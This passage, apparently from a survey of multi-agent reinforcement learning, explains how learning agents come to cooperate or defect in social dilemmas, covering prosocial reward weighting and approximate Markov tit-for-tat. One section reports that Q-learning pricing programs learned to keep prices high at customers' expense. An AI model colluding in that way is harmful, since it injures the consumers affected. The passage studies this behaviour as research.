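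$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new situation and $\eta$ the learning rate. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, and sometimes explores by trying another.

Sandholm and Crites had their Q-learners play against either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. Every learner found the best way to play against tit-for-tat, so they could learn to cooperate when the partner already reciprocated. All of them had trouble against another learner, which Sandholm and Crites attributed to the partner's changing behavior and its lack of a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation.

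They also varied how much history the learners received, how they stored it and how long they explored. Learners with longer histories and longer exploration did best. Simple lookup tables did better than recurrent neural networks, which can in theory retain information from arbitrarily far back. Remembering the partner's behaviour evidently helped little unless the agent could also learn how to respond to it.

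### Gathering and Wolfpack, 2017

Two decades later, Leibo and colleagues studied when deep Q-learners, which replace the table with a neural network, become aggressive in games where players move around a space. In Gathering, the apple game described earlier, firing the beam earns no direct reward. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out of the game, then trained the agents for 40 million steps.

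The agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often otherwise. Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the cost of conflict, though the removed player bears that cost and the shooter gains from it. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. When either wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when this bonus or the radius was larger. A larger radius makes cooperation easier because a wolf doesn't have to wait for its partner to come so close. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

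When the researchers reduced each game to a two-by-two table of average rewards, both could come out as a Prisoner's Dilemma. But larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and less in Wolfpack, where coordinating a hunt is harder to learn than hunting alone. So a naive learner may be peaceful only because it hasn't learned to fight, and a more capable one may be more aggressive. The networks were tiny by later standards, with two layers of 32 units by default.

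Patient agents, which gave more weight to future rewards, also defected more in both games, whereas patience makes cooperation sustainable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gathering, patient agents probably defected more because the reward for shooting a rival comes only later. The agents also responded only to their current view of the board, so they could not reciprocate. When apples grew back fast enough, even patient agents had no reason to shoot.

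### Q-learners that do cooperate

Naive learners don't always end in defection. In the best-known counterexample, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Rival firms that keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, since each could win sales by undercutting. In a column about the work, *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, Denicolò and Calvano (2019) wrote that even relatively simple programs systematically learn "sophisticated collusive strategies".

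Such a result has two possible explanations. Each program may have learned that undercutting provokes a price war, which would be reciprocity, or each may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Prices would be high in both cases, but only the reciprocal programs would be hard to exploit.

Failure to explore can produce cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues note that several papers found Q-learners can cooperate even without memory, when they cannot reciprocate and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. This can happen because the update rule changes only the estimate for the move the agent made. Suppose a memoryless agent ignores future rewards and has a learning rate of 0.15. After a long spell of mutual defection, its estimate for defecting is 1. If both agents then switch to cooperation by chance, its estimate for cooperating climbs to 3. A random defection now earns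 5 but raises the estimate for defecting only to 1.6. The agent needs five such trials before defecting looks better than cooperating, and if exploration fades quickly enough, it never makes that many.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes removed this blind spot by having the programs also update their estimates for moves they had not made, and prices quickly fell to the one-round equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that the difference comes from how the programs explore, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), they accept that high prices sometimes emerge even where collusion is impossible by design, and examine how the rate and manner of exploration determine whether the result is genuine or spurious collusion.

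One way to tell the two apart is to make one program deviate and see whether the other punishes it. In the pricing experiments, according to Kasberger and colleagues, prices fell after a deviation and then gradually recovered, which fits reciprocity. But pricing strategies are complicated, so it is hard to say exactly what the programs have learned. This is much easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where we can read the strategy of a Q-learner that remembers one round directly from its table.

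Kasberger and colleagues compared learning programs with people in twelve versions of the game. A lone defector always earned 50, two defectors 25 each and a lone cooperator 12, while the reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. They combined each reward with four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95 and trained 1,000 pairs of programs per version. With settings taken from the pricing experiments, the programs' average cooperation rate never exceeded 60%. People cooperated more in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs 0.35%.

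Some of the cooperating programs had learned tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. But with a reward of 48 and a discount factor of at least 0.9, the most common strategy was what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and average 36.5 points each. Against a player that always defects, this strategy would average 18.5 points and the defector 37.5. The programs that learned it cooperated half the time and had no effective protection against a defector.

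Raising the programs' expected number of random trials per table entry from 20 to 1,000 reduced cooperation in most versions. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, cooperation fell from about 40% to 20%. But at a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48, it rose enough to exceed the rate among people by 2 to 4 percentage points. In the versions most favourable to cooperation, win-stay lose-shift became the most common strategy and win-shift lose-shift declined. This suggests that both explanations are correct, but for different games: more exploration removes cooperation that depends on ignorance, but where cooperation is very rewarding, learners can also find a strategy that punishes defection.

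Theoretical work supports the possibility of genuine reciprocity, within limits. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners that remember one round can settle on win-stay lose-shift, given suitable initial estimates. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) uses the payoffs, the discount factor and the amount of exploration to predict where cooperation gives way to defection. Learners can defect even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. With a reward of 32, a discount factor of 0.95 and extensive exploration, 92% of Kasberger and colleagues' programs always defected, although mutual win-stay lose-shift was an equilibrium.

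The strategies that programs learn also depend on their training partners. In the main experiments, each program trained with the same partner throughout, so the two could settle into a pattern that was never tested against other programs. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners within larger groups, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The programs still cooperated less than people did.

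## Agents that value their partner's reward: a gain in the Stag Hunt, a risk in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A naive learner defects because its learning rule ignores how its moves affect its partner's reward. The most direct remedy is to have the agent maximise its partner's reward as well as its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer replace the agent's own reward with the prosocial utility defined earlier, $(1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$, and leave the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. Their experiments compare selfish agents ($\alpha = 0$) with agents that weight both rewards equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) and so maximise the pair's total. This change can increase the agent's own reward in the Stag Hunt, but it makes the agent easy to exploit in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

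### Why a prosocial agent needs less confidence to hunt

In one version of the Stag Hunt, hunting together gives each player a reward of 2, foraging gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to hunt. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ values the four outcomes as follows.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 2 | −0.5 |
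| **Agent forages** | −0.5 | 1 |

Hunting alone now looks less bad, because the partner still gets its 1 point. Foraging while the partner hunts looks worse, because it leaves the partner with −2. If the partner hunts with probability $p$, hunting is better when

$$2p - 0.5(1-p) > -0.5p + (1-p),$$

which holds for any $p$ above 0.375. The equal weighting has halved the confidence that the agent needs.

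Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a more general result, for games in which a forager may also earn more if its partner hunts. Let $h$ be the payoff from a joint hunt, $c$ the payoff from foraging while the partner hunts, $m$ the payoff when both forage, and $g$ the payoff from hunting alone. They call the game a generalized Stag Hunt if $h > c \geq m > g$. Repeating the calculation with these letters gives Peysakhovich and Lerer's threshold,

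$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - \alpha(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}.$$

Only the numerator contains $\alpha$, and it shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. This is the core of their theorem, which states that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either player's $\alpha$. If one player's $\alpha$ is high enough, learning can lead only to joint hunting, unless the players start out certain of each other's moves. That player then hunts even when it thinks its partner is unlikely to. The partner learns to expect this and does best by hunting too, even if it is entirely selfish.

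This guarantee starts at $\alpha = (m-g)/(c-g)$, where the threshold reaches zero. In the ordinary Stag Hunt, foraging gives the same reward whatever the partner does, so $c = m$ and the guarantee starts at $\alpha = 1$. Only an agent that ignores its own reward is then sure to hunt. Equal weighting guarantees hunting only if $c + g \geq 2m$, that is, if one hunter and one forager together earn at least as much as two foragers. They earn less in the ordinary game, so an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ still needs some confidence that its partner will hunt.

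New policies typically choose each move about half the time, so a natural starting belief is that the partner will hunt with probability 50%. When hunting alone yields −2, two selfish players both start below their threshold of 75% and learn to forage. Two players with $\alpha = 0.5$ both start above theirs and learn to hunt. If only one player is prosocial, it starts above its threshold and its partner starts below. They are more likely to learn to hunt together than two selfish players are, but the outcome depends on which one switches first.

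A corollary extends the theorem to symmetric games with more than two strategies. It requires that every pair of strategies form a generalized Stag Hunt, and that the only equilibria without randomizing be those where both players choose the same strategy. As before, one player whose $\alpha$ is above some threshold is enough to bring both to the best equilibrium. The proof compares strategies two at a time and shows that choosing the riskier, better one never lowers the partner's payoff, so an agent that cares enough about its partner has no reason to avoid it.

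### Matrix games with two and five players

The theorem describes players who respond to their beliefs, whereas policy-gradient agents only adjust the probabilities of their moves. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore trained pairs of these agents on the two-player game, varying the penalty for hunting alone. Each pair started from random policies and played 400 rounds. The researchers measured behaviour over the last 50 rounds and averaged the results over 300 repetitions.

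Selfish pairs often ended up foraging when hunting alone carried a high penalty. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither change guaranteed a joint hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe a version with 2,000 rounds per pair and a 5% chance of a random move in each round. A single prosocial agent also improved the outcome in that version, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular training set-up.

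They then tested groups of five, where each agent chose one move per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, four agents played only against a fifth in the centre. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a fully connected network, where every agent played against the other four, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

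The confidence threshold helps to explain the difference. Suppose that hunting alone pays −2 and one agent always hunts. If that agent is the centre of a star, the other four face a partner who is certain to hunt, so they should hunt as well. In the fully connected network, the committed hunter is only one of each agent's four neighbours. A selfish agent needs its neighbours to hunt 75% of the time on average, so the other three must still hunt at least 67% of the time, compared with 75% without the committed hunter.

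The weak-link game was harder still. Each of five players chooses an effort $e_i$ from 0 to 5, and everyone benefits according to the lowest effort in the group:

$$R_i = A \min_j e_j - e_i.$$

If $A$ is above 1, any effort level that all five agents share is an equilibrium, and the best equilibrium is for all of them to choose 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran the game 100 times for each setting, with prosocial agents that gave weight to the group's average reward. Coordination on the best equilibrium remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial and $A$ was high.

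A rough calculation shows why prosociality helps so little here. If the other four players choose at random, an agent that raises its effort from 4 to 5 lifts the group's minimum only when all four have chosen 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds. The extra effort is wasted in every other round, so a selfish agent would gain from it on average only if $A$ exceeded 1,296. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ counts each unit of its own effort as a loss of 0.6 instead of 1, but $A$ would still have to exceed about 778.

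### Grid games and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained neural networks on four two-player games in which hunting or foraging requires a series of actions. Three of the games take place on a five-by-five grid.

In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 point to whoever reaches it. A stag gives both agents 5 points if they step on it together, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2. In Escalation, each agent earns a point whenever they step together onto a marked square that keeps moving. If one breaks off, the other loses points, and the loss grows with the length of the streak. The fourth game applies the same idea to Atari Pong. Both agents earn a point for every hit, and if one misses the ball, the other loses more points the longer the rally has lasted.

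All agents started from random policies and learned by playing each other. Training lasted 200,000 episodes in the first two games, up to 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 games in Pong. The researchers compared one agent's reward when neither, one or both of the pair were prosocial. They used its ordinary reward, the right measure for a designer who cares only about that agent, rather than its prosocial utility.

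Coordination generally fell with higher risk and rose with prosociality. In both Escalation games the gains varied smoothly, because there are many policies between breaking off at once and continuing for a long time. In the other two games the choice was closer to all or nothing. Having one prosocial agent helped in Harvest, where an agent moving at random often comes across a mature plant and discovers that waiting brings more reward. If one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.

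Making only one agent prosocial helped little in the Markov Stag Hunt. The stag chases the nearest agent, so early in training an agent tends to meet it alone and take the penalty. Even a prosocial agent then learns to keep away. When both agents were prosocial, each had another reason to join the hunt, because joining spared its partner the penalty. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents didn't learn to hunt at all, because they almost never reached it together by chance. A prosocial preference can only reinforce cooperation that already happens at least occasionally.

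### The same preference in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In these games, an agent gains nothing by exploiting a partner who cooperates. With the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the prosocial utility gives the following values.

| $\alpha$ | Both cooperate | Agent defects on a cooperator | Agent cooperates with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
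| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The table reflects the two limits given earlier: cooperating with a defector is better once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2, and cooperating with a cooperator only once it exceeds 0.4. We can also see both limits in the slope that a naive learner follows. If the partner cooperates with probability $y$, whatever happened before, the slope of the agent's utility in its own cooperation rate is

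$$5\alpha - (1 + y).$$

For a selfish agent this is always negative, so the agent learns to defect, as described earlier. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is always positive, so the agent learns to cooperate with any such partner without needing memory.

At $\alpha = 0.3$ the slope is $0.5 - y$, so the agent learns to cooperate if its partner cooperates less than half the time and to defect if its partner cooperates more. If one of two such agents happens to cooperate slightly more than the other, the difference grows until that agent always cooperates and the other always defects, for rewards of 0 and 5. Moderate prosociality can therefore lead one agent to exploit an otherwise identical one. Game theorists call a game with this structure Chicken.

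This pattern depends on the payoffs. The limit is $(P-S)/(T-S)$ against a defector and $(T-R)/(T-S)$ against a cooperator, where $T$ is the temptation payoff, $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for a lone cooperator. Changing the payoffs to 5, 4, 2 and 0 swaps the two limits, to 0.4 against a defector and 0.2 against a cooperator. An agent with $\alpha = 0.3$ then does best to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so the dilemma has become a Stag Hunt. A moderate $\alpha$ helps when the fear of exploitation, $P-S$, is larger than greed, $T-R$, and backfires when it is smaller.

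In a simple version of the dilemma, where cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by a fixed amount and raises its partner's by a larger one, the two limits coincide. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) uses such a game with agents that carry artificial genes. Each agent adds to its own reward its partner's reward multiplied by their genetic similarity. Cooperating then raises the agent's combined reward whenever the partner's gain, multiplied by the similarity, exceeds the agent's loss. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule.

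With the conventional payoffs, weighting both players' rewards equally works well when a designer controls both players. But if only one agent is prosocial, a selfish partner soon learns to defect against it. The partner then gets 5 points per round and the agent gets 0, as in the earlier ten-round example.

### How much weight does cooperation need?

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turn the limit on $\alpha$ into a measure of how severe a dilemma is. They find the smallest multiple of the total reward that each player would need as a bonus before a socially best outcome became an equilibrium. For the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma, this multiple is 2. With that bonus, a player values mutual cooperation at $3 + 2 \cdot 6 = 15$, the same as defecting on a cooperating partner, $5 + 2 \cdot 5 = 15$. The player is then giving a weight of 3 to its own reward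 and 2 to its partner's, the same ratio as at $\alpha = 0.4$.

The selfishness level of the Stag Hunt is 0, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. The measure therefore doesn't capture the problem that Peysakhovich and Lerer address, which is how to get learners to reach that equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer find that the level is infinite for the Tragedy of the Commons and for some standard models of competition between firms, which means that no finite bonus makes the best outcome an exact equilibrium in those games.

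Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate a similar limit by training agents. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two players, $s$ equals $1 - \alpha$, so the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma has a limit of 0.6. The researchers first train selfish agents, then lower $s$ in steps until the group earns about as much as it does under the best setting. In one game with seven agents, the group earned an average total of 208 when each agent kept 46% of its reward, 295 when it kept 33% and 540 when it kept 29%. At 29%, each agent weighted every other agent's reward two-fifths as much as its own.

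The formula resembles a prosocial preference, but the arrangement is a contract that binds everyone. If two players share equally and one defects on the other, the rewards of 5 and 0 become 2.5 each, which is less than the 3 the defector would have earned by cooperating. An agent that merely values its partner's reward receives no share of it.

### When a self-interested designer should choose a prosocial agent

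Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude from their theorem that in a generalized Stag Hunt, an agent can raise its own expected payoff "after convergence" by increasing its $\alpha$. But the agent may lose reward while its partner is still learning. If hunting alone yields −2, each round of it earns the agent 3 points less than foraging would, and each later round of joint hunting earns it only 1 point more. If the partner takes 100 rounds to join in, the agent needs another 300 to break even.

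If the partner never adapts, the agent gets nothing back for the reward it gives up. Suppose the partner hunts half the time whatever the agent does. That is above the prosocial agent's threshold of 37.5%, so the agent hunts and earns 0 on average. A selfish agent would forage and earn 1. The partner gains 2 points per round from the prosocial agent's choice, but the agent's designer loses 1.

A designer who cares only about its own agent's reward should therefore make it prosocial if the partner can learn, the interaction lasts long enough, and neither player can gain by exploiting a cooperator. The agent also needs enough influence over the outcome, as it has in a pair or at the centre of a star-shaped network. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner's ability to learn is a disadvantage for the designer. A better learner discovers sooner that defecting earns more reward, so the designer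 needs an agent that can stop cooperating.

It may be hard to tell in advance which kind of game the agent will face. Peysakhovich and Lerer have in mind an agent entering an environment it does not yet understand well, and a large environment may resemble a Stag Hunt in some places and a Prisoner's Dilemma in others.

Keeping $\alpha$ at or below 0.5 also helps when both agents are well-meaning, because each then accepts a loss only if its partner gains at least as much. At higher values, both can end up worse off. For example, an agent that can give up 5 points to give its partner 1 will do so once $\alpha$ exceeds five-sixths, and if both agents do, each loses 4 points. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or less, valuing the partner's reward can slow learning, because a reward that the agent has little influence over mostly adds noise to its learning signal.

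### Observing, comparing and trusting rewards

Outside a simulation, an agent can rarely observe its partner's reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that methods of this kind rely on information an agent could not get by interacting with the world. They instead have each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees the others observe and do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

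They tested this in three games where agents must pull a costly lever, clean a shared river or leave apples to regrow. In all three, the best agents of this kind earned more reward than agents trained only on their own reward. In the lever and river games, they matched agents that could see the true rewards. In the apple game, agents with that access earned a higher total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. The estimates were weakest in that game, partly because a large penalty for firing or being hit by a beam dominated the reward model.

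The method requires every agent to have the others' observations and actions during training. It also recovers the partner's actual reward only if both agents have the same reward function. If their reward functions differ, the agent uses its own to judge what benefits its partner.

An agent that sees its partner's reward may still be unable to compare it with its own, because the two may be in different units. Suppose the partner records its rewards in units ten times smaller, so that it reports 50, 30, 10 and 0. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ then behaves as if its $\alpha$ were about 0.91, and always cooperates. If the partner's units are ten times larger, the same agent behaves as if its $\alpha$ were about 0.09, and always defects.

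Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, add the logarithms of the players' rewards instead of the rewards themselves. Their main motive is fairness, since a plain sum can favour a very large sacrifice by one player as long as another gains more. (Other fairness preferences, mostly for larger groups, come later.) Logarithms also remove the problem of units, because multiplying all of a player's rewards by ten only adds a constant to their logarithms. If the agent gives weight 1 to its own logarithm and $\alpha$ to its partner's, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when

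$$\alpha \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

But the result now depends on the zero point of the payoff scale, which the designer still has to choose. The formula requires positive payoffs, so a constant must be added to the conventional ones, which include a 0. Adding 1 to each payoff gives a limit of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55, although the players' choices and their differences in reward stay the same.

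A partner may also misreport its reward if it benefits from doing so. An agent with $\alpha = 0.3$ normally defects against a cooperator, but if its partner reports three times its true rewards, the agent behaves as if $\alpha$ were about 0.56 and cooperates unconditionally. Estimating the partner's reward from its visible outcomes prevents this. A contract to exchange rewards also discourages exaggeration, since the partner must transfer a share of the reward it reports, but it may then have an incentive to underreport.

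A partner doesn't need to lie to exploit a prosocial agent, however. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, try to solve both problems together. Their agent learns to predict its partner's response to each of its possible moves. It then estimates the partner's prospects by applying its own Q-function, its estimate of future reward, with the two players' roles swapped:

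$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat{a}_j, a_i).$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two players' moves, and $\hat{a}_j$ is the predicted response. For instance, when the agent considers cooperating with a likely defector, the second term is what the agent itself would expect to gain by defecting on a cooperator. The players need the same available moves and the same order of payoffs, but the sizes of those payoffs can differ.

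The agent also learns a second policy, trained to lower the partner's reward by changing the plus sign to a minus. It switches between the two policies according to how its partner behaves. In tests that included the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, agents that all used the cooperative policy learned to cooperate faster than agents trained on shared rewards. A single agent that switched at the right times also led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting.

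## Agents built to reciprocate: judging a partner by value, by outcome and by influence

Tit-for-tat can copy its partner's last move because one move in the Prisoner's Dilemma means "cooperate" and the other means "defect". In the Coin Game, a player moves up, down, left or right, and a step left might be a theft or might mean nothing. A reciprocating agent therefore needs another way to tell whether its partner is cooperating. It can estimate what the partner gains from a move, track its own reward, or estimate how the partner's move changes its own prospects.

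### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) for an agent that can practise a game at length but then plays it only once, with a partner it has never met. The agent prepares by self-play, in which two learners of the same kind train together. Training produces a pair of defecting policies, $\pi^D$, when each learner receives only its own reward, and a pair of cooperative policies, $\pi^C$, when each receives the sum of both rewards. Training on the sum is easier because two learners with the same objective are equivalent to one learner that controls both players.

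The agent starts the real game with $\pi^C$. After each move $a$ that the partner makes in a state $s$, the agent estimates how much the partner gained by not making the cooperative move instead:

$$D_t = Q_2(s, a) - Q_2(s, \pi^C_2(s)).$$

Here $Q_2(s,a)$ is the total reward that the partner can expect if it makes move $a$ now and both players cooperate from then on. Lerer and Peysakhovich call $D_t$ the debit. The agent keeps a running total, $W_t = W_{t-1} + D_t$, and cooperates as long as the total stays below a threshold $T$. Once the total passes $T$, the agent plays $\pi^D$ for $k$ steps, resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating. It chooses $k$ so that the punishment costs the partner more than the partner gained:

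$$V_2(\text{cooperate throughout}) - V_2(\text{defect for } k \text{ steps, then cooperate}) > \lambda W_t.$$

Both values are the partner's expected rewards when the two players follow the same plan. The parameter $\lambda$ is greater than 1, and increasing it makes the punishment harsher.

If the partner made the cooperative move, the debit is 0. Otherwise, the agent estimates the debit by simulating $2B$ copies of the game for $M$ steps from the current state. The partner begins with its actual move in half of the copies and with the cooperative move in the other half, and both players then follow $\pi^C$. The debit is the difference between the partner's average totals in the two halves.

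Suppose the agent is red, its partner is blue, and the partner takes a red coin that the agent would have reached three steps later. In the copies that begin with the theft, the partner immediately gets 1 point. The next coin can also appear three steps sooner, because this version of the game has only one coin on the board at a time. A new coin takes about ten steps to appear. If the players need another four steps to reach it, a cooperating player earns on average half a point every 14 steps, so the three steps are worth about 0.1 points and the total debit is about 1.1.

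With $\lambda = 2$, the punishment must make the partner lose more than 2.2 points. While both players grab every coin, each averages 0 points per coin instead of 0.5, so the punishment must last for about five coins, and the agent loses as much as the partner.

The debit does not include the agent's own loss of 2 points. A partner that hurt the agent without gaining anything would therefore accumulate no debit, and amTFT would keep cooperating with it. This weakness doesn't appear in the Coin Game because a thief always gains a point.

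### When the threat is strong enough

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that amTFT gives its partner a reason to cooperate, provided that the agent knows the true values and responds to any positive debit. Let $d^*$ be the most that the partner can gain from a single uncooperative move in any state. Write $V_2^{CC}(s)$ for the partner's expected reward from state $s$ onwards if both players cooperate, and $V_2^{DD}(s)$ for its expected reward if both defect. The theorem requires that, in every state,

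$$V_2^{CC}(s) - V_2^{DD}(s) > \frac{d^*}{\gamma}.$$

In other words, the partner must lose more from permanent mutual defection than it can gain from one defection. The discount factor $\gamma$ appears because the punishment starts one step after the defection. Under this condition, even a partner that knows exactly how the agent works does best by cooperating while the agent cooperates and defecting while the agent punishes it.

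The proof uses the fact that if a player can't gain from any single departure from a plan, it can't gain from a series of departures either. During a punishment, the agent ignores what the partner does, and the theorem assumes that $\pi^D$ is then the partner's best response. During cooperation, the partner gains at most $d^*$ by departing. Because the players discount future rewards, a long but finite punishment hurts the partner almost as much as permanent defection would, so a punishment of some finite length $k$ outweighs the gain.

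In the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with mutual cooperation, a player gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 points per round under mutual defection. The condition becomes $2/(1-\gamma) > 2/\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must exceed one half. This is essentially the same limit as for grim trigger. It is lower than the two-thirds required for tit-for-tat because amTFT can punish for more than one round. At $\gamma = 0.9$, two rounds of punishment are enough.

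Unlike tit-for-tat, an amTFT agent goes back to cooperating after $k$ steps whatever the partner did in the meantime. Lerer and Peysakhovich compare this to win-stay lose-shift, which also returns to cooperation after mutual defection.

The drawback is that a permanent defector gains each time the agent returns to cooperating. With two rounds of punishment, the defector gets 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of 2.33, while the agent averages 0.67. Generous tit-for-tat with $g = 1/3$ gave the same two averages. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that in an endless game the defector can exploit the agent infinitely often, and suggest raising $\lambda$ after each punishment. If every punishment lasted twice as long as the one before, starting from two rounds, a defector could exploit the agent in only nine of the first thousand rounds, instead of 334. But if the agent wrongly punished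 a well-meaning partner nine times, the ninth punishment would last 512 rounds.

### Three measures and two games

Lerer and Peysakhovich evaluate a strategy $X$ on three measures. They write $S_1(X,Y)$ and $S_2(X,Y)$ for the average rewards of the first and second player when the first plays $X$ and the second plays $Y$. The strategies $C$ and $D$ are the trained cooperator and the trained defector.

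$$\text{SelfMatch}(X) = S_1(X,X)$$

$$\text{Safety}(X) = S_1(X,D) - S_1(D,D)$$

$$\text{IncentC}(X) = S_2(X,C) - S_2(X,D)$$

Self-match is the reward a strategy $X$ earns when it plays a copy of itself. Safety is the reward $X$ earns against a defector minus what it would have earned by defecting too, so a negative value is a loss from exploitation. The incentive to cooperate is how much more a partner earns by always cooperating with $X$ than by always defecting.

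For the Coin Game, Lerer and Peysakhovich averaged results over 1,000 games for each pairing. Besides amTFT, they tested a version of grim trigger that defects forever as soon as its partner departs from the cooperative policy.

| Agent | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

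Two amTFT agents earned almost as much as two cooperators. A partner earned 65 points by always cooperating with amTFT and 32 by always defecting, so it did better to cooperate. A defector still earned far more against amTFT than the 2 points it earned against another defector, and the amTFT agent lost 16 points by repeatedly giving the defector another chance.

Grim trigger behaved almost exactly like the defector, even with a copy of itself. A cooperative player can often reach its own coin by going left then up, or up then left. If the trained policy goes left first and the partner goes up first, grim trigger treats the difference as defection. When amTFT simulates both moves, the partner earns about the same either way, so the debit is close to 0. Judging by value lets amTFT cooperate with partners that have learned to cooperate in a slightly different way.

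On these scores, whether a selfish designer should prefer amTFT depends on which partners the agent will meet. Against the cooperator, the defector earned 109 points and amTFT earned 69. Against another defector, the defector earned 2 and amTFT earned −14. The defector did worse only when the partner was amTFT, earning 32 where an amTFT agent earned 63. If all other partners are defectors, amTFT has the higher average when more than about 34% of partners also play amTFT. If the others are unconditional cooperators, the threshold rises to about 56%, because amTFT does not exploit them.

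The results are less clear in the Pong game, where a player loses 2 for conceding a point and gains only 1 for scoring. Lerer and Peysakhovich report that amTFT averages −2 when it plays itself, compared with −1 for two cooperators and −7 for two defectors. They also report a safety of −1 and an incentive to cooperate of 2.5. But in their full table of match results, a cooperator and a defector both average about −4 against amTFT, which implies an incentive close to 0, and amTFT's safety comes out at about −4. amTFT still loses much less to a defector than a cooperator does, but the evidence that it rewards cooperation in Pong is weak.

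### Can amTFT teach a selfish learner?

The tournament partners followed fixed policies. To see how a partner would adapt, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent in the Coin Game against a "teacher" whose strategy stayed the same. Against the cooperator, the new agent learned to take every coin. It learned to do the same against the defector, but much more slowly, because the defector was so quick that a beginner rarely reached a coin. Against amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both players eventually earned more than in the match between two selfish players.

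This is a stronger test than playing against the trained defector, since a learner can look for any weakness in the teacher's strategy. The result also fits Sandholm and Crites's finding that Q-learners easily learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat but have trouble cooperating with each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat the test in Pong, because the learner had to give so much weight to distant rewards that its training became unstable.

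However, the teacher must see the state of the game and the partner's moves, know the partner's reward function, and have a simulator it can run during play. Replacing the simulations with a neural network that estimates $Q_2$ directly would save computation, but small errors add up. If the network overestimates each debit by 0.01, the partner's total debit will be 5 points too high after 500 steps, which is slightly less than five stolen coins would add.

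The games used to train such a network also lack the most important examples, those of what happens after a theft, because cooperative players never take each other's coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore added a second stage of training in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves. Agents using the resulting estimates could sustain cooperation in the Coin Game, though less well than those using simulations.

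### When two agents disagree about what cooperation is

In asymmetric games, the policies with the largest total reward may heavily favour one player. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a designer can train the cooperative policies on a different objective, such as one that also penalises inequality. But two designers may then choose different objectives.

In one game from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), two players each choose B or S and earn nothing unless their choices match.

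| | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses S |
|---|---|---|
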